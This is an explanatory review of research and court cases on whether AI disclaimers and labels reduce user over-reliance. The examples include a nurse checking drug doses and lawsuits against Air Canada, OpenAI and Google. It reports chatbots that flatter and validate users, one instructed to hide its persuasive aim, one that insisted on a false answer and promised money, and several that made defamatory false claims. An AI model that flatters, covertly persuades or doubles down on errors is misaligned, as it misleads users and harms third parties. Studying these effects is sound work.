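*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports another favourable result, in which a warning helped people recognise false passages written by a language model without making them doubt genuine ones. Even so, warned participants recognised only 32% of passages with minor falsehoods and 57% of those with major ones. They were also asked to judge accuracy, whereas people using an answer to get something done, such as a nurse with a patient waiting, are not looking for errors in the same way.

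### Labels about flattery and persuasion

Some labels describe how a chatbot behaves instead of saying only that it is an AI or may be wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified.

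One group saw no label, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But these labels did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

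The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit labels had estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations on people's belief that they were right, close to the significant effect of 0.11 on how objective they found the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, and the confidence intervals for this belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the labels may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. The evidence is firmer on willingness to make amends, which the longest label almost certainly did not increase by as much as 0.15.

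Spearing and colleagues found a similar pattern with false information, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Telling people in advance that AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce how much particular false claims influenced their reasoning.

A more recent experiment shows that a specific label can change a chatbot's influence on users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The fieldwork took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began requiring chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

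| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made practically no difference, and a statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points. The full disclosure halved the shift. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade, so participants learned something they could not have guessed.

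It is unclear why this disclosure worked better than the warnings about flattery. The two experiments differ in subject, model, wording and outcome, and praise for one's own conduct may be harder to discount than an argument about policy. Neither experiment tested factual errors. The successful disclosure revealed the chatbot's hidden purpose, and a hospital could not copy it because a chatbot that gives a wrong dose has no such purpose.

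### Stating uncertainty about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a single answer, which is closer to what the nurse needs. In their medical experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone could consult any source.

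For one of these three groups, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw no such phrases.

With the first-person wording, people agreed with the AI on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% when it expressed no uncertainty. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that were not significant. An exploratory breakdown shows where the gain came from:

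| Answers that participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed uncertainty | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without the phrase | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with the phrase | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without the phrase | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with the phrase | 83% | 48% |

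Wording that expressed the AI's uncertainty reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. On questions where the AI's answer was misleading, people who saw this wording still got about half wrong, compared with about a third for people who had no AI.

In this study, people in the first-person group also reported doing their own internet search on 34% of questions where the AI expressed uncertainty and 23% of those where it did not. This difference is some of the best evidence that a notice can prompt people to check, although it relies on self-reports. The groups as a whole did not differ significantly in the sources they used.

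People in this experiment showed little sign of taking a missing warning as approval. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the two uncertainty groups were right 44% and 33% of the time, no worse than the 33% in the group that never saw the AI express doubt.

Kim, Liao and colleagues added the phrases at random, so they were as common on right answers as on wrong ones. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong could help more. But if people reacted as they did in this experiment, they would still follow about half of the wrong answers, even with a model that expressed doubt about every wrong answer and no right ones.

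### Sources and known weaknesses

Users who are told to check an answer have to spend time doing so, and giving them a source reduces that time. Blanchard and colleagues highlight a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Visible contradictions in an explanation had a similar effect. Explanations alone made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because a reasoned answer feels complete.

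A link to a source helps only if the user opens it. One participant in the uncertainty experiment assumed that the AI was right whenever a link's title seemed to give the same answer. A link to a general page on the drug could reassure the nurse without helping her, while a link to the line on kidney patients would let her check the dose in seconds.

An operator can also tell users where its model tends to fail. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review covers, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A hospital might warn that its chatbot often gives the standard dose even when a patient has failing kidneys. The hospital would first have to find this weakness by testing the model, and the warning would not help users catch errors that the tests had missed.

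More detail does not always help. In the LSAT experiment, participants who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but were not significantly better at separating good advice from bad. The highlighting marked words that the model had been unlikely to choose, but such words can be correct. Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted notices promising, but caution that no study has compared how people react to them in high-risk and low-risk subjects.

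### Proposed reasons for the weak effects

The most familiar explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. This idea has a long history in computer security. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson and colleagues, 2016), cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), discusses why the brain gets used to security warnings. Both Bo papers, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, expect the effects of their notices to fade with repetition, but none of them tested this.

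Participants used the chatbot for a single short session, so fading attention during the experiment can't explain most of the weak results. They could have already been used to such notices when they arrived, especially the medical students, who saw ChatGPT's standard wording. If people do get used to disclaimers, the disclaimers would have less effect in daily use than in the experiments.

Researchers have tested two other explanations more directly: that people overlook the label, and that it tells them nothing new. In the persuasion experiment, 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, which is evidence against the first explanation. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% knew that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one. This supports the second explanation for labels that identify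 an AI. That explanation may also apply to the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes", since most people already believe that, but the survey can't prove it.

The remaining explanations are still conjectures:

- Kıyak and colleagues suggest that their students trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their reliance further. A trial with more trusting users could test this.
- Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feeling understood, which their labels did not reduce. They also think that people may believe the warning applies to others, or that the label may give them a false sense of understanding the system.
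- Some people may read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more, as a few did in a survey of 52 people by Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*.
- Checking may simply take too long. Several people told Kelley and colleagues that they use AI to save time and that checking defeats the purpose.

The last explanation matters for disclaimers in general, because they assume that people who trust an answer less will check it more. Someone in a hurry may distrust an answer and use it anyway. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier research has not directly tested this assumption in everyday chatbot use.

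### What a field experiment would require

Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how people respond to false answers from an organisation's own chatbot in real use. The nearest equivalent for disclaimers is the study in the database course, which covered one assignment.

Testing whether a disclaimer changes what users do can take many questions when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a hospital shows a disclaimer to half of its nurses, and its chatbot gets 2% of dosing questions wrong. Nurses act on 80% of wrong answers without the disclaimer and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 290 wrong answers in each group, or about 29,000 questions in total. At 1,000 questions a day, that would take about a month, or longer if each nurse tends to behave the same way every time.

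Someone would also have to find the wrong answers. Pharmacists would need about 1,450 hours to check every answer at three minutes each, and they would have to stop any wrong dose before it reached a patient. A less laborious design would plant known errors in training exercises with invented patients, but nurses might be more careful when they know someone is assessing them.

In either design, the hospital's software could record whether a nurse opened the drug reference, which entry she read, and what she then prescribed or queried. A short question after some answers could measure how much she doubted them. If the trial ran for several months, the hospital could also compare the first week with the last to see whether nurses stop responding to the notice.

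## How often disclaimers appear and what courts make of them

Disclaimers can influence only the users who see them, and newer AI models seldom include them in answers about health. Operators also use disclaimers to protect themselves against lawsuits, where one may help them even if it didn't prevent the error.

### An audit of medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions based on common internet searches and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. With each image they asked a patient's question, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They submitted every item to each model three times between February and April 2025, so they tested the older and newer models at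 about the same time.

For the health questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%:

| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for professional advice. They searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't mention the model's own limits. By this definition, "10 mg, but confirm this with a pharmacist" has no disclaimer, although it would probably help the nurse more than a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The 0.97% therefore doesn't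 mean that the other answers encouraged people to rely on the AI alone.

The decline was also less steady than it appears in the table. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, accounts for most of the 2024 figure. If the 2024 average gives each model equal weight, as the 2023 and 2025 averages do, the other eight models from 2024 averaged about 1.3%.

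Disclaimers were always rare on questions like the nurse's. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, included a disclaimer with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models included almost none. The average across all four is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published figure, so the rate for images seems to have halved.

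Models added more disclaimers to images that showed signs of serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added them to 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. That is sensible if a mistake about cancer does more harm, but it doesn't help users identify the wrong answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined whether disclaimers accompanied potentially harmful answers in ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1 did not add noticeably more disclaimers in the cases where it gave more of these answers, though ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate link.

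### What the audit leaves out

Sharma and colleagues reached every model through its API, so they could not see notices that an app displays around the answer. ChatGPT's app, for example, shows "ChatGPT can make mistakes" even if the model writes no disclaimer. The audit shows that models stopped writing warnings, but patients may still see one in the app. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing APIs with websites.

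Later studies found much higher rates, but none repeated the audit with the same questions and definition. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covers back pain, 82.8% of 250 text answers had a disclaimer. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer. When the task involved images, 28% of 50 answers had a disclaimer, and those two models included none.

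*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. The hip study defined disclaimers somewhat more broadly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because its example, "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis", would probably have counted in Sharma and colleagues' audit too. The wording of the questions or the way researchers accessed the model may also matter, so a rate from one study is a poor guide to how often a particular chatbot will display disclaimers.

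### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

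The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, in which a company carelessly gives false information and a customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because customers had no reason to think one page more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

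The ruling doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot might be wrong. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal found that the airline had not proved this defence.

### A radio host and a journalist who had seen the warnings

OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

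*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the order at length. The court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, two of which relied partly on the warnings.

First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the output also contained contradictions and other signs of error. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

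The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court treated the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users as evidence against actual malice. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

The case would probably have failed even without a disclaimer, given that admission. Goldman notes that lawsuits of this kind would be over if such warnings were enough to defeat a defamation claim, but he thinks this case was too weak for anyone to learn much from it about liability.

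*Moffatt* and *Walters* ended differently more because of how the users responded than because of the notices. Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money as a result, while Riehl soon recognised the error and nobody lost anything. The legal claims also differed, since a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, but a customer who relied on a company's careless statement does not have to.

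### Google's attempt to use the same defence

The activist Robert Starbuck sued Google over false statements from its AI tools, including that he had a criminal record. Google cited *Walters* in its defense. It argued that no reasonable person would have relied on the output given its warnings, and that the warnings counted against actual malice. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

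The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including proof of the warnings users received. The Delaware court had no evidence of what Google's notice said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. It left the effect of the disclaimers for a later stage.

Starbuck also says he told Google about false statements that came before the ones he is suing over. A general disclaimer may be a weaker defence for a company that knows about a specific error and doesn't correct it, but the court has not decided this. At this stage it had to assume his allegations were true.

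In another American case, Wolf River Electric claims a large loss, unlike the plaintiff in *Walters*. It says false statements by Google cost it $24.7 million in 2024. So far the court has ruled only on procedure. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that in January a federal judge found Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court.

### The German ruling on AI search summaries

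In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. Some of these claims were not in any of the pages Google had linked, apparently because the software had confused the publishers with other companies.

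The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because the software had combined and evaluated the sources to produce something new. Google was therefore directly responsible, without the legal protection that search engines have for other people's content. The publishers had less to prove than Walters did, because they wanted an order to stop the statements, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an order.

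Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company is liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which publishers are liable even though readers could read the full article. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

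Few users check the sources of AI summaries. Zeller's *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

This ruling leaves open whether a clear warning next to the text would protect an operator in Germany. According to Zeller, Google told the publishers that the feature warns users about possible errors. But the court found that the summary itself contained no indication that it might be unreliable, and some explanations were visible only after a click on a menu symbol. The court's reasoning about headlines suggests that even a clear warning might not have helped much.

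The decision is also preliminary, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to challenge it. A few days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark dispute over AI summaries that mentioned branded perfumes. *KI Flash* (2026), in which the law firm SKW Schwarz compares the two cases, explains that the Berlin summaries largely repeated the linked search results, so the court did not treat them as Google's own advertising.

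German courts have also applied this responsibility to a smaller operator. In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) reports that in May an appeal court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot's false claims about its doctors. The chatbot had called two of them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The ruling was not yet final when Eckert wrote.

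### A Chinese provider that had warned its users

The Hangzhou Internet Court gave more weight to disclaimers. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025, while Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.

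The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if it had been careless. It found no carelessness, partly because the company had used standard methods to improve accuracy. The company had also placed conspicuous notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. As in *Walters*, the court noted that the user had suffered no actual harm.

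This reasoning would give less protection to a hospital. According to CTILS, the court said providers must give conspicuous warnings at the right time and place when professional questions involve someone's safety. It also said services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards. A general notice on the welcome page would probably not be enough for a chatbot that recommends drug doses.

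### Notices that the speaker is an AI

The Hangzhou court described a duty to disclose both that an answer comes from an AI and that it may be wrong. Other laws, including the EU transparency rule that began to apply in August 2026, require only the first disclosure.

New York and California (SB 243) have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* says such laws require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Lawmakers hope these reminders will make users less dependent on it.

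This kind of reminder doesn't prevent wrong doses, because the nurse already knows that she is using software and the reminder doesn't tell her how often the software makes mistakes. The audit's definition partly blurs this distinction, since Sharma and colleagues searched for phrases including "I am an AI". In the experiments on users, labels that only identified a chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on how much it influenced them.

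### Whether reminders can harm distressed users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeatedly reminding users a chatbot isn't human may fail or even do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary of their case, several studies found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know they are not talking to a human. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

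The argument that reminders cause distress relies on research about people who get support from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. They warn that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they point to a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its world.

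The evidence that users already know is fairly strong, and it agrees with the persuasion experiment, where nearly everyone knew even without a label. The evidence of harm is much weaker, because a single death can't show what a reminder caused, and the studies on sadness don't compare users who received reminders with users who did not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when chatbots should send reminders and when they should pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want researchers to test the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence.

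They expect less risk in conversations that are not emotional. Their argument is about reminders that an AI companion isn't human, so it gives a hospital no reason to remove a notice that a dose may be wrong.

### Shifting responsibility and reducing error

In both cases where warnings helped the company, *Walters* and the Hangzhou case, the user had doubted the false answer and nobody had proved a loss. Neither court had to decide what happens when someone sees a general notice, believes a wrong answer anyway and is harmed. That would be the nurse's situation if she gave the 10 mg. An operator can't assume from these rulings that its disclaimer would protect it in such a case.

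A disclaimer also reaches only the person who reads the answer. Walters, the Munich publishers and the nurse's patient could not protect themselves by reading a notice on someone else's screen. If the notice protects the operator in court, the loss may fall on someone who never had a chance to check the answer.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling because it holds a company responsible for its AI's output. One argument for holding the company responsible is that it can often prevent the error more easily than the user can. The Munich court pointed out that Google could have compared its summary with the pages it was based on, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. Such a comparison could have caught the false connection before anyone read it. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading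 answer so it could update its chatbot.

The opposing argument is that no developer can prevent every error. The Georgia court warned that if companies were liable for any mistake, however careful they had been, none could operate a model like ChatGPT without facing liability. The Hangzhou court thought strict liability would hold back innovation. Both courts preferred to ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.

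Under that approach, a notice can count as part of reasonable care even if it does not reduce errors. A court could give operators a stronger reason to reduce errors by also asking what they did to find and correct them. For the hospital, that might mean records of how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose, how often nurses catch the mistake, and what the hospital changed after the last one.
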